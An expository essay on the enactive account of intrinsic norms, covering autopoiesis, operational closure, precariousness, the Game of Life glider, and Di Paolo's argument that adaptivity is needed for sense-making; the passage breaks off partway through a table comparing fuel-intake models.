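# Adaptivity, precariousness and norms of a system's own in the enactive account of sense-making

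## What it means for a norm to be a system's own

The enactive approach in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind tries to understand minds by starting from living bodies. It took its name from *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, and has since split into several varieties, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*. The variety that deals with norms comes mainly from Thompson, Ezequiel Di Paolo and their co-authors. They hold that because a living thing must keep producing itself and can fail to, things can go well or badly for it in a way they cannot for a stone or a household appliance.

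A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. If it lets the room drop to 12 degrees, it is broken, but only by the standard of the person who set it. Had that person chosen 12, the same behaviour would have been faultless, and the device would have lasted just as long. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from a chemical that repels it, without anyone having set a target for it. If it finds no food, its metabolism runs down and it eventually ceases to exist. This would happen even if no biologist ever observed it, so sugar seems to be good for the bacterium regardless of anyone else's standard.

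A norm, as the term is used here, is a standard of better and worse that something can fail to meet. A law of physics is not a norm in this sense, because nothing can fail to obey it. A norm is imposed if it comes from a designer, user or observer, and intrinsic if it comes from the system's own organisation. Whether a norm belongs to a system depends on where it comes from and whether it would still hold if every designer, user and observer went away. Being physically inside the system is not enough, since a thermostat's setting is inside the thermostat but comes from a designer or user.

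### Kant's natural purpose

Proponents of the enactive answer usually trace it back to Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant called organisms "natural purposes", meaning things that are in some sense both cause and effect of themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* gives two conditions for being a natural purpose. First, the parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole. A watch meets this condition, since each wheel is there for the sake of the whole watch. Second, the parts must be cause and effect of one another's form. A watch fails this condition because no wheel makes or repairs another.

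A tree meets both conditions. The tree grows its leaves, and without leaves the trunk and roots would not survive. It also turns what it takes in into its own kind of substance, and it produces other trees. Kant added that some organisms, unlike watches, regrow lost parts.

Although the description so far seems to fit something whose standards are its own, Kant thought that observers bring the purpose to the tree, even if they can't help doing so. He held that human understanding works from parts to wholes, so when people meet a thing whose parts depend on the whole, they can make sense of it only as if a plan of the whole had come first. A different kind of understanding, one that grasped wholes directly, might find a purely mechanical explanation of the same organism. Kant wrote that no human being could hope to explain even a blade of grass that way, so biologists have to reason in terms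 of purposes. Reasoning this way guides their inquiry but doesn't settle what organisms are in themselves.

In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) tried to remove this restriction. They agreed with Kant that an artefact's purpose lies outside it, while an organism's purpose is to keep itself in existence by organising itself. They thought that biologists had since learned enough to treat this purpose as a real feature of the organism. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends a similar attempt in the philosophy of biology, the "organisational approach", which grounds purposes in the self-maintaining organisation of living things. Critics doubt that self-maintenance can ground purposes.

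Weber and Varela took their inspiration from Hans Jonas, a twentieth-century German philosopher who saw metabolism as the defining mark of life. An organism constantly exchanges its matter, and its form lasts only because of that exchange. For Jonas, an organism exists only through its continued activity, so it is always in danger of perishing, and its first concern is its own continuation.

### Autopoiesis

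Weber and Varela thought Jonas lacked an empirical theory of how matter could organise itself in this way. Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana had developed one in Santiago, Chile, in the early 1970s. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. In *Autopoiesis* (1974), Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe illustrated it with a computer simulation of a minimal case. The fullest statement of the theory is in Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980).

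An autopoietic system, on their definition, is a network of processes that produce components, where the components do two things:

1. through their interactions they continuously regenerate the network of processes that produced them;
2. they make the network a concrete unit, with a boundary, in the space in which they exist.

The living cell is the standard example. Its DNA helps to specify its proteins. Some of those proteins, the enzymes, take part in making other proteins, nucleic acids and fats, while small molecules called metabolites help to set the speed of the reactions. Fats and proteins also form the membrane, which keeps the catalysts together. Without it, they would drift off into the surrounding water, and the reactions would slow drastically or stop. The metabolism therefore produces the membrane that it depends on.

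Maturana and Varela contrasted this with cars and crystals. None of the processes in a car produces the car's components, which are made in a factory. They called machines that produce something other than themselves allopoietic. A crystal also has an organisation, but it consists in how the components are positioned relative to one another and involves no production.

Maturana and Varela also described the autopoietic system as a homeostatic machine, meaning one that holds some variable steady. The variable in this case is the system's own organisation, by which they meant the relations of production that define it. A cell's molecules can be replaced and much of its structure can change, but the cell disintegrates if those relations lapse. In a thermostat, by contrast, the temperature being controlled is unrelated to the organisation that makes the device a thermostat.

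Maturana and Varela called living systems "purposeless systems". They argued that talk of purpose arises when an observer places a machine in some wider context, sees how its outputs relate to its inputs there, and calls the result its aim. An observer can do this with any process that runs a predictable course, so ascribing a purpose reveals nothing about how the machine works. They treated "function", and even "regulation", in the same way. If they were right, the bacterium is in the same position as the thermostat, and the only norms involved are the biologist's. By 2002 Varela had changed his mind, and he and Weber argued that self-production brings a purpose with it. Enactivists have come to dispute whether self-production alone is enough for a system to have a purpose.

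### Operational closure

Autopoiesis describes cells better than it describes other systems. An animal consists of autopoietic cells, but Weber and Varela denied that the animal is itself an autopoietic system, since it doesn't construct itself in the same way. Varela had already addressed this difficulty in 1979 by generalising autopoiesis to operational closure, which still requires processes to depend on one another in a circle but doesn't require them to produce components. He did this so that he could look for the same pattern in nervous systems and immune networks.

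In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson explain this with a procedure that a scientist could follow. She picks some processes that interest her, intervenes on them one at a time, and watches the others. If intervening on one process makes another stop or disappear, the first was an enabling condition of the second, and she draws an arrow from the first to the second. If the intervention merely alters the other process, they call this a contextual effect, and she draws no arrow. Their example is the temperature of the laboratory. Changing the thermostat setting makes the room warmer or cooler, which is a contextual effect. Unplugging the air conditioning ends temperature regulation altogether, so she draws an arrow.

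When the drawing is done, she looks for an operationally closed set of processes, which is one where every process has at least one arrow from another process in the set and at least one arrow to another process in the set.

The procedure would apply to a cell roughly as follows. If the membrane ruptures, the metabolic reactions fail, so there is an arrow from membrane to metabolism. If metabolism is blocked, the membrane is no longer repaired and decays, so there is also an arrow from metabolism to membrane. Metabolism stops without sugar, so there is an arrow from the sugar supply to metabolism, but none back, because the supply doesn't depend on the cell. Metabolism enables the release of waste, so there is an arrow from metabolism to waste release, but again none back. Cooling the dish by a degree only slows the reactions, so it adds no arrow. Membrane and metabolism therefore form the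 closed set, while sugar and waste lie outside it, even though the cell needs sugar.

Closure in this sense is therefore different from isolation. Di Paolo and Thompson give the example of plants, which need sunlight to photosynthesise, although the sun does not depend on them. The closed network can also extend beyond the skin. Some insects and spiders stay under water by trapping air bubbles in the hair on their abdomens, and oxygen passes from the water into the bubble as the animal uses it up. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Di Paolo and his co-authors count such bubbles as part of the animal's closed network.

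Part of the procedure's appeal is that the scientist chooses which processes to examine but not whether they enable one another. If she ignores the membrane, she will miss the loop. Later work may show that the closed network is larger than she thought, but the part she found was already closed.

The definition is still rather easy to satisfy. Read literally, it lets two unrelated cells count as one closed set, so it also needs to require that the arrows connect the members into a single network. Even a thermostat can arguably meet the definition, depending on which processes an observer picks out. A steady room temperature doesn't keep the thermostat or the heater in existence, so no arrow seems to lead back to them. But an observer could instead treat the clicking of the switch and the swing of the temperature as two processes, and find that in a well-insulated room each stops without the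 other. Di Paolo and Thompson concede that trivial cases of closure exist, and give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of simple units in which the resting state of each can depend on the resting state of the others. They therefore reserve the word autonomy for systems that are operationally closed and also precarious, meaning that a process in the network stops or runs down once the network no longer supports it.

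### The viability set

Closure gives the system a boundary that no observer has stipulated, but closure alone doesn't make anything good or bad for the system. To explain how things can be good or bad for it, enactivists borrow an idea from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Design for a Brain*, first published in 1952, Ashby described an animal by its "essential variables", quantities such as body temperature that must stay within certain limits for the animal to survive.

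Suppose a list of numbers *x* describes the state of a system at a given moment, such as its temperature, energy reserves and internal salt concentration. All the possible values of *x* form a space *X*. The viability set *V* is the region of *X* in which the system keeps its organisation. The edge of *V* is the viability boundary, and an organism that crosses it dies.

A thermostat, like a bacterium, has a viability set, since it melts if it gets hot enough. But its target of 20 degrees is unrelated to that set, and its owner can change the target at will without bringing the device any closer to melting. When a bacterium feeds, this directly affects whether it stays inside its own viability set *V*, and its own organisation determines the boundary of *V*. Enactivists therefore locate the norm in the bacterium. A stone also has a range of conditions in which it remains a stone, but no process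 of its own keeps it there, so a viability set without self-production gives no norm either.

The borrowing from Ashby is contested. Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that his framework and the theory of autopoiesis rest on different and often incompatible assumptions. They say that autopoiesis necessarily involves self-production and an intrinsic instability, which an "Ashbyan interpretation" overlooks. Their objection seems fair, because a diagram of *X* with a region *V* marked on it looks the same whether the system is continually rebuilding itself or is static. *V* can therefore help account for a system's own norms only when combined with the account of self-production. It also divides states only into those in which the system survives and those in which it doesn't, and a norm of better and worse needs more gradation than that.

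### The development of the enactive account

The enactive account of a system's own norms developed over about thirty years. Varela generalised autopoiesis in 1979. In 1991, the year of *The Embodied Mind*, he also argued that sucrose has no significance as food until a bacterium's metabolism makes use of it. *Life after Kant*, published in 2002 after his death, connected these ideas to Kant and Jonas. In 2005, Di Paolo objected that self-production must be supplemented by what he called adaptivity, the capacity to distinguish tendencies towards the viability boundary from tendencies away from it, and to counteract the former. Thompson's *Mind in Life* gave the approach its most extensive philosophical treatment in 2007. Two years later, Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of agency that includes a norm of the system's own among its requirements.

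## What precariousness means for a network of processes

A network can be operationally closed without being precarious. A cellular automaton, for example, could have units that form a ring, with each unit staying at rest only while both its neighbours are at rest. If a scientist disturbs one unit, the two beside it also leave their resting state, so she draws an arrow from the disturbed unit to each of them. Once she has done this for every unit, each has arrows coming in and going out, and the set is closed. But the units don't make or repair one another, and a unit that leaves its resting state still exists.

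According to Di Paolo and Thompson, Varela's 1979 formal definition of autonomy seems to have required only closure. They think this leaves out much of what "autonomy" suggests, such as acting spontaneously and generating norms, so they add precariousness to the definition.

### What happens without the network

A process in a closed network is precarious if it would stop or run down without the network's support. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) explains that precariousness ensures that a system preserves its identity through activity, whereas closure alone could be an inert property.

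Di Paolo and Thompson argue that an enabling relation holds only in particular circumstances, and that removing the whole network changes those circumstances. A process that stops when another process in the network stops might therefore continue if the whole network disappeared. On their account, this is why the precariousness condition is not redundant, even though each process in the network already depends on another.

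A simplified cell shows how this can happen. It has three processes that form a closed loop. Membrane upkeep holds together the catalysts of a fuel-making reaction, the fuel drives a fat-making reaction, and the fats go into maintaining the membrane. Suppose also that the surrounding water contains the same fuel but the membrane keeps it out, and that the catalyst for fat-making is attached to a grain of mineral, so it can't drift away.

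If the scientist blocks fuel-making, fat-making stops for lack of fuel, so she draws an arrow from one to the other. But if the rest of the network disappears, so does the membrane. Fuel from the water then reaches the mineral grain, and fat-making continues. Fat-making depends on the network while the network exists but can outlast it, so it is not precarious.

| Process | What it needs from the network | What happens if the rest of the network disappears | Precarious? |
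|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane upkeep | Fats | The membrane decays | Yes |
| Fuel-making | A membrane around its catalysts | The catalysts drift apart and the reaction stops | Yes |
| Fat-making, with fuel in the water | Fuel | Outside fuel arrives and the reaction continues | No |
| Fat-making, with no fuel in the water | Fuel | The reaction stops | Yes |

Moving the cell to water without fuel makes all three processes precarious, although nothing inside the cell has changed. To tell whether a network is precarious, a scientist therefore has to know what the surroundings would do in the network's absence, as well as examine the network itself. Remote possibilities of rescue don't count. Surgeons can keep a donor heart beating in a machine for hours, but an ordinary heartbeat is still precarious because no such machine takes over when the rest of the body fails.

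Di Paolo and Thompson accept that all material processes are precarious if one waits long enough, but their definition concerns how much difference the network makes to whether a process continues. A cell's membrane and metabolism meet the condition because both soon fail if they are separated. The definition excludes a boulder, even though it decays too. If someone splits it in two, each half goes on weathering much as before, because neither half was protecting the other.

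*Pregnant Agencies* answers the same objection differently. It holds that organisms are precarious mainly because they must both produce themselves and stay distinct from their surroundings, and too much of either would destroy the other. For example, a cell would starve if it sealed itself off completely and dissolve if it let everything through. This condition is stronger than the counterfactual one, since parts can depend on one another without opposing one another.

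Di Paolo and Thompson similarly suggest that the network rests on a "double negation", in which each process tends to stop and the others prevent it from stopping. The membrane in the example is always decaying, and it stays in place because new fats arrive faster than it decays. On their view, any one process would kill the organism if it ran unchecked, and the organism survives because its processes restrain one another, not because each contributes positively to its survival, as people usually think. The organism must constantly counteract its own parts, which is why it needs energy and matter from outside and why it acts without waiting for something to prompt it.

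The definition of precariousness implies that each process would stop without the others. The further claim that each process would be lethal if the others failed to restrain it does not follow from the definition, so biologists would have to check it case by case. It is true of uncontrolled cell growth, but less obvious for, say, membrane repair.

### Systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility

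In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) divide precariousness into three types of fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. They argue that each type depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which are emergent. An emergent aspect disintegrates unless something keeps maintaining it, while a hardwired one needs no maintenance.

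Systemic fragility is a property of the whole system. A system can be precarious in this sense only if its identity emerges from some underlying medium, and it can fall back into that medium when it loses its integrity, as a cell can dissolve into a mixture of chemicals. The ring of resting units has no comparable identity to lose, because the resting state is what the medium is like when no individual is there. This helps to explain why the ring's closure seems trivial. The triviality is harder to explain with the counterfactual test, since a unit in the ring does leave its resting state when its neighbours leave theirs.

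Processual fragility can be read as the property that the counterfactual test checks for, namely that the individual processes can't continue without the network. The simplified cell partly lacks this property when there is fuel in the water. The cell as a whole can still fall apart, but one of its processes would then continue without it.

A thermodynamically fragile system must keep taking in energy and matter to stay away from equilibrium. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) uses precariousness in this sense and traces normativity to it. Anyone who accepts this reading must decide whether flames and hurricanes, which are fragile in the same way, also have norms.

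Two playing cards leaning against each other show why this requirement is needed. Each card stays up only because the other does, so if staying up counts as a process, the pair is operationally closed. Each process also passes the counterfactual test, since removing one card makes the other fall, and the pair can collapse into two flat cards. But the cards use no energy and do nothing to stay upright. Di Paolo and Thompson could deny that staying up is a process, but they let the scientist decide what counts as one, so they would need a further criterion to rule the cards out. A requirement of thermodynamic fragility excludes them directly.

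A model can therefore include one type without the others. If the programmer declares that a cell exists and gives it a variable for being alive, the existence of the whole is hardwired. If the cell has to emerge from simulated chemistry but the chemistry runs without an energy supply, the whole is fragile while its thermodynamic basis is secure.

### The glider

Beer and Di Paolo illustrate the three fragilities with a glider in John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. The Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. A glider is a pattern of five cells that are on. In an otherwise empty grid, it returns to its original shape every four steps, having moved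 one cell diagonally. The cells that make up the glider therefore keep changing, much as the molecules that make up an organism do.

Randall Beer has used the glider as a toy model of a living individual since 2004. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, he divided all the disturbances a glider can undergo into those that destroy it and those that don't. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) works out the glider's viability region from its organisation.

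Beer and colleagues start with what they call processes. Each process takes a cell and its eight neighbours and determines whether the central cell will be on or off at the next step. It can turn the cell on, turn it off, keep it on or keep it off. Because the resulting cell then helps determine what happens around it, one process can enable others. The researchers count the layer of off cells around the glider's on cells as part of the glider, and treat this layer as its boundary. Processes at the boundary depend partly on cells outside the glider, so the researchers leave the states of those cells open and trace what follows from each possibility.

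The resulting network has 352 processes and 5,912 dependency links. Of the processes, 32 have incoming links but no outgoing ones. They correspond to cells that the glider sheds as it moves, which Beer and colleagues compare to waste. These 32 processes lie outside the glider's closed network, just as the release of waste lies outside a living cell's, which leaves 320 processes within it.

The network specifies which processes depend on which, and each process specifies how its own nine cells are arranged, so an algorithm can fit the processes together like a jigsaw. It recovers 16 possible glider configurations: two shapes, each in four orientations and two mirror-image forms. The researchers then replace each bundle of links between configurations with a single arrow, which shows how a glider can change from one configuration into another and still be a glider. It can do so in six classes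 of surroundings, and any other surroundings destroy it.

To draw the viability region, Beer and colleagues need to consider the glider together with two layers of surrounding cells. The inner layer affects the glider directly. The outer layer matters because the glider may move into part of the inner layer, and the state of that part will depend partly on the outer cells. This gives 78 cells in total, and so 2^78 possible arrangements, which they sort as follows.

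| Arrangement of the 78 cells | Number of arrangements |
|---|---|
| A central glider that survives the next step | 183,360,743,800,832 |
| A central glider that disintegrates at the next step | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |
| No central glider | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |

Arrangements with a central glider make up the viability region. Those in which the glider survives the next step form the interior, and those in which it disintegrates form the boundary. Almost the whole region is boundary, since the glider survives the next step in only about 1 in 786 arrangements if all are counted equally. In a diagram of a smooth viability set, by contrast, the boundary is a thin line around a large area.

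The figure of 1 in 786 is better understood as a measure of how few kinds of surroundings a glider can tolerate than as its chance of surviving in a typical run. Counting all arrangements equally amounts to tossing a coin for each cell around the glider, which gives it very crowded surroundings. In an empty region, it survives every step. To find out how gliders fare in practice, one has to run the automaton. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer followed how the density of gliders changes from random starting conditions and explained the changes in terms of how often gliders form, persist and break up.

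### Limits that come from the system and limits that a modeller sets

Beer and colleagues call a viability limit intrinsic if it comes from the organisation and operation of the system's own components, and extrinsic if someone imposes it from outside. Ashby's essential variables are usually extrinsic in practice, since a modeller chooses the variables and decides how far each may vary. The cells that matter for the glider's survival differ from one transition to the next and include cells in the environment, so no fixed list of essential variables would cover them.

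McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026) reviewed the field in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* and found that most models of real cells use extrinsic limits. Some tumour models, for instance, treat a region as dead when its oxygen falls below a threshold. In a detailed simulation of *E. coli* colonies exposed to antibiotics, a bacterium dies when a hole in its membrane exceeds a certain size. The modellers may have good experimental reasons for choosing that size, but they could change it, like the setting on a thermostat. If they doubled it, the simulated chemistry up to the original limit would be the same, but more bacteria would count as survivors.

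Nobody can move the glider's limit in this way. An arrangement belongs to the boundary because the rules of the grid turn it into something that isn't a glider. Moving the limit would require changing the rules or what counts as a glider.

Deciding what counts as the same glider still requires a choice. Beer and colleagues treat a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation at all, and they acknowledge that the viability region would look different if they counted a glider that re-formed straight away as having survived. The same problem arises with another pattern in the Game of Life, a square block of four on cells that stays unchanged indefinitely. If someone switches one cell off, the other three bring it back at the next step. Under the strict rule, the block has perished and a new one has replaced it, though it would be at least as natural to say that the block has recovered.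 *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) describes two more lenient rules: one grants identity to a pattern as long as it has the potential for closure, and the other as long as some organisational closure persists, even if it is a different one. Di Paolo and Thompson may be right that whether a network is closed doesn't depend on the observer, but whether it remains the same individual over time seems to depend partly on which rule the observer adopts.

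Dormancy raises a version of this problem in biology. According to McShaffrey and colleagues, dormant organisms with almost no metabolic activity can revive. If closure requires the processes to be running, a dormant spore has nearly lost it, yet few people would call the spore dead. Under a rule based on potential closure, the spore counts as alive. But its structures persist for a time with hardly any support from the network, so it is less precarious than an active cell, even though it seems closer to death.

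No one can currently come close to deriving an intrinsic limit for a real cell. McShaffrey and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how finely to divide a cell into processes, or which processes are essential. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, extended the theory to a family of automata with larger neighbourhoods and then to a continuous counterpart. These systems are still far simpler than a bacterium.

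### Whether a computation can be precarious

Functionalists identify a system by what its parts do and how they interact, whatever the parts are made of. Di Paolo and Thompson argue that no such account can fully capture precariousness, because precariousness is not a positive property. A cell's membrane, for example, decays without metabolism because none of its properties lasts long enough to sustain it, not because some component has the function of making it decay.

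A programmer can add a decay function to a simulation, such as one that removes 1 per cent of the membrane at each step. Di Paolo and Thompson respond that in a genuinely autonomous system, whatever carried out this function would itself be precarious. In a simulation it isn't, since the computer applies the function as reliably at the millionth step as at the first. They accept that a simulation can be accurate enough for many purposes, but they think a full model of autonomy may have to be a material system.

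This argument is weaker than it looks. The decay function is meant to represent the physics of membranes rather than a part of the cell, and the laws of physics don't change either. If an unchanging law of decay disqualified the simulated cell, it would disqualify the real one too. It also doesn't matter much that precariousness is a lack of something. Di Paolo and Thompson define it as what a process would do if the network were absent, and a functional description can include a condition like "stops unless the others are running".

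The enactivist can still say that the material matters for some other reason. Gershenson (2009), in *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, argues that it doesn't. Putting an animal in a blender leaves the same molecules but destroys the organisation, and the animal dies. When a digital organism dies, the physical change is in the computer memory that encoded it, and Gershenson thinks its death consists in the loss of organisation, just as an animal's does. He grants that digital organisms are easier to preserve, since people can copy them and they usually live in closed environments, whereas biological organisms have to do thermodynamic work to maintain themselves.

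Enactivists put great weight on the work a system does to keep itself in existence. *Every body's gotta eat* argues that a system has its own existence as a goal only if it actively seeks the energy to rebuild the constraints that embody it, and would irretrievably disintegrate otherwise. A simulated cell may repair its simulated membrane, but it doesn't repair the memory chips it runs on or obtain electricity for them. Mario Villalobos had argued that even a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can be self-determining in Maturana's sense because its organisation forms closed feedback loops. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) replies that feedback loops aren't enough for the kind of autonomy that living things have, since computers don't build themselves and people have to design and manufacture them.

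A functionalist can point out that a bacterium doesn't maintain its carbon atoms either. Every system depends on some lower level that it doesn't maintain, and for a simulated cell that level is the computer. Atoms last without upkeep while computers need engineers and a power supply, but plants need a sun that they do nothing to sustain, and Di Paolo and Thompson don't count this dependence against plants. The more telling difference is that a bacterium uses the energy it takes in to rebuild itself, and stops when it dies, whereas a computer can draw much the same power whether the cell it simulates is alive or dead. The simulated cell is fragile in its simulated world, but the physical processes that realise it don't depend on its survival.

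The cognitive scientist Tom Froese connects precariousness to death and meaning. In *Life is precious because it is precarious*, Froese (2017) argues that computational theories of mind can't explain why anything matters to an individual, because they have no place for its mortality. On his view, each living thing has a single existence that nothing could replace, and its life matters to it because it has to keep bringing about the conditions that this existence depends on. He adds that this won't satisfy anyone looking for a functionalist solution.

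Irreplaceability does separate organisms from programs, since a programmer can delete a digital organism and restore an identical one from a copy. But it's hard to see why it should determine whether things matter to the organism while it's alive. Gershenson suggests that chemists may one day make artificial cells and recreate the same organisation after one dies. If they could do this for a bacterium, sugar would presumably be no less good for the original. Froese's argument seems to rest mainly on the organism's need to keep creating the conditions of its own existence, and a perfect copy wouldn't remove that need.

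Recent experiments have looked for something like precariousness in more complicated automata. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* examined growing neural cellular automata, in which each cell of a grid runs a small neural network and the cells together grow a shape and repair it after damage. Small updates continue after the shape is finished. When the researchers suppressed these updates, the shape became worse at recovering from damage. They call this "an empirical analogue of precariousness". It is an analogue rather than an instance because Di Paolo and Thompson's condition requires a process to stop or run down without the network, which is more than losing some capacity for repair.

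The glider partly supports each side. It exists only as a computed pattern, but its viability limit is intrinsic, so the functionalist can reject the claim that the limits of computed things must always come from a modeller. It also has a form of double negation, because an on cell with no on neighbours goes off at the next step, and the glider's cells prevent this from happening to one another. The off cells in its boundary, however, would stay off if the glider vanished from an otherwise empty grid. Whether that makes them exceptions to precariousness depends on how one counts processes. Beer and colleagues distinguish a process by all nine cells involved, so they would treat staying off in an empty region as a different process.

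An enactivist can point out that the grid and its rules are hardwired. Nothing in the standard rules corresponds to energy, and a glider in an empty grid continues forever without doing any work, so it has at best an analogue of thermodynamic fragility. If precariousness requires only that an individual can fall apart and that its parts depend on one another, then a computation can be precarious. If it also requires the individual to do physical work to keep existing, the glider doesn't qualify, and neither would a much more detailed simulation on the same kind of computer. On either reading, the glider lacks adaptivity, because it can't detect the outer layer of cells that helps determine whether it will survive, or avoid a collision.

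## Adaptivity and the argument that self-production alone gives no better or worse

Weber and Varela thought that producing itself was enough to give a living system a point of view on its surroundings. An individual that produces itself, they wrote, is "ipso facto a locus of sensation and agency". In 2005, Di Paolo reconstructed their reasoning in three steps so that he could identify the one that fails:

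- (A) A self-producing system marks itself off as a unit and thereby sets a norm, namely that its self-production should continue.
- (B) The system evaluates what it encounters by that norm.
- (C) Self-production therefore implies sense-making, meaning behaviour governed by norms that the system itself brings forth.

Weber and Varela describe the organism as having two purposes, which correspond roughly to the norm and the evaluation. The basic one is to maintain its own identity. The other is to give meaning to its surroundings, which turns an environment (the physical impacts that reach the organism) into a world (that environment as the organism evaluates it). A stimulus matters only because of what it means for continued self-production, so it either attracts or repels. They conclude that every contact with the world has some value for the organism, and speak of "a ubiquitous scale of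 value".

Di Paolo accepted that a self-producing system has a norm. He denied that it must therefore evaluate anything by that norm.

### Conservation and homeostasis

A scale of value needs more than two positions, but autopoiesis has no degrees. If its network keeps going, a cell with a damaged membrane is just as autopoietic as an undamaged one. The norm of continued self-production therefore gives no basis for ranking the encounters that a system survives.

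Di Paolo's example is a fall from a cliff. A fall of 45 metres takes about three seconds, and the person's metabolism continues until the impact. By the norm of continued self-production, nothing goes wrong during the fall, and after the impact there is no longer a system to evaluate anything. An onlooker who knows about the ground can say that the fall was bad for the person, but then the onlooker is applying the norm. Real people are terrified when they fall because they can detect where they are heading, an ability that the definition of autopoiesis does not require.

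Di Paolo (2008), in *Extended Life*, traces the problem to the way the theory treats time. Time enters the theory only through conservation: the organisation stays the same over some interval, or else the system has disintegrated. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), a study of simulated automata, includes a formula that shows how little this involves. If *O* is a system's organisation and *V* is the range within which it counts as intact, the system's persistence over a period τ is

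*L*(τ) = Pr[*O* is in *V* at every moment from *t* to *t* + τ, given that *O* is in *V* at *t*].

This is the probability that an organisation that is intact now will stay intact for the whole period. It doesn't depend on how the organisation stays intact. The study therefore separates whether an organisation persists from whether its interaction with its surroundings serves any function.

Maturana and Varela described the autopoietic system as homeostatic, with its own organisation as the variable it holds steady, so a defender could reply that active compensation was part of the theory from the beginning. Di Paolo gives two answers. The first is that a homeostatic variable can go out of bounds and come back, as body temperature does in a fever, but an organism whose organisation goes out of bounds is dead. The second is that the definition of autopoiesis allows a system to survive by luck.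 A system that cannot compensate might happen to be somewhere that leaves its self-production undisturbed, and it would still be autopoietic, even if fragile and short-lived.

The defender could say instead that the definition requires the components to regenerate the network continuously, and that regenerating something already counteracts its decay. That seems right, and it means self-production is never merely passive. But a cell could meet this requirement by replacing its membrane fats at a constant rate, whether the membrane was growing or shrinking. A cell that speeds up repair when the membrane shrinks does more than the definition requires.

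Weber and Varela also appeal to experience. They argue that people know purpose first from their own desire to go on living, and can recognise it in other organisms because they are alive themselves. This doesn't support the step that Di Paolo rejects. People notice threats and respond to them as well as producing themselves, so they can't tell from their own experience what self-production alone would be like, if it were like anything.

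Thompson (2011) accepts that minimal self-production can't ground purposes and norms. He also concludes that without adaptivity nothing is "recognizably living". But someone who holds Maturana's original position could accept Di Paolo's objection and see no need for a remedy, since Maturana never thought that living systems had purposes.

### The definition of adaptivity

Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, adopt the definition that Di Paolo proposed in 2005. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its states and its relation to the environment. When its states are close enough to the viability boundary, this has two results:

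1. the system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from tendencies that lead away from it, and acts on them accordingly;
2. it consequently turns the tendencies that lead towards the boundary into ones that lead away, or brings them closer to doing so, and this keeps it from reaching the boundary "with an outward velocity".

The phrase "in some circumstances" means that adaptivity has limits. A fish that leaves warm water for cooler water is adaptive even though it could not save itself in boiling water. "Its states and its relation to the environment" covers both internal changes and changes in how the system interacts with its surroundings, as when a person who is cold shivers or goes indoors.

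"Close enough" means that the system needn't do anything while it is far from danger. Barandiaran and Moreno observe that organisms usually seek out better conditions as well as avoiding fatal ones, so their regulation is graded by a "sense of well-being". This goes beyond the definition but comes nearer to Weber and Varela's scale of value.

A tendency is a direction of change. Two states can be equally far inside the viability set while one is heading for the boundary and the other away from it. This difference gives the system something to treat as better or worse while it is still alive. The system must also act on the difference, and the second result requires the action to succeed. Slowing a decline brings it closer to a recovery, but a system that only ever slows its decline still dies eventually.

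The words "outward velocity" allow a system to touch the boundary and turn back. Body temperature, for example, might rise to the highest tolerable value and then fall. This fits models in which the modeller imposes the limit of a smooth viability set. In such models, as Beer and colleagues point out, some boundary states lead out of the set, some back in, and others along its edge. But on the boundary they derived for the glider, every state leads to disintegration at the next step, so an adaptive glider, if there could be one, would have to stay off the boundary altogether.

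Adaptivity supplements self-production but doesn't replace it. A thermostat that detected which way the temperature was heading would still regulate the room by its owner's standard.

### A store of fuel

Suppose an organism has 5 units of fuel, uses 1 unit a minute and dies when it has none left. If it takes in 0.8 units a minute, its store after *t* minutes is

5 + (0.8 − 1)*t* = 5 − 0.2*t*,

so it dies after 25 minutes. If it takes in 1.2 units a minute, its store is 5 + 0.2*t* and keeps growing.

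At the start, the organism is in the same state in both cases. After 10 minutes, it has 3 units in one case and 7 in the other, but it is equally alive in both. The level of the store also doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. An organism with 2 units and an intake of 1.2 is in less danger than one with 5 units and an intake of 0.8, and its store will be the larger one after seven and a half minutes.

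An analyst can tell such cases apart whether or not the organism does. Beer and colleagues describe a method for dividing a modelled viability set into states from which the system will persist and states from which it will die within a finite time. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) presents a geometric partition of this kind for single agents and for several agents together. If intake stays at 0.8, the organism will die whatever level it starts at, and the analyst can work this out in advance. The organism treats the two cases differently only if it registers the trend and changes its intake in response.

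The table compares five versions of the organism, each starting with a store of 5 units. The last version checks its current store against its store a moment ago. If the store is falling and has dropped below 4, the organism raises its intake from 0.8 to 1.2 and keeps it there.

| Version | If it uses 1 unit a minute | If it uses 1.1 units a minute | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant intake of 0.8 | Dies after 25 minutes | Dies after about 17 minutes | No |
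| Constant intake of 1.2 | Store grows | Store grows more slowly | No |
| Registers the fall, but intake stays at 0.8 | Dies after 25 minutes | Dies after about 17 minutes | No |
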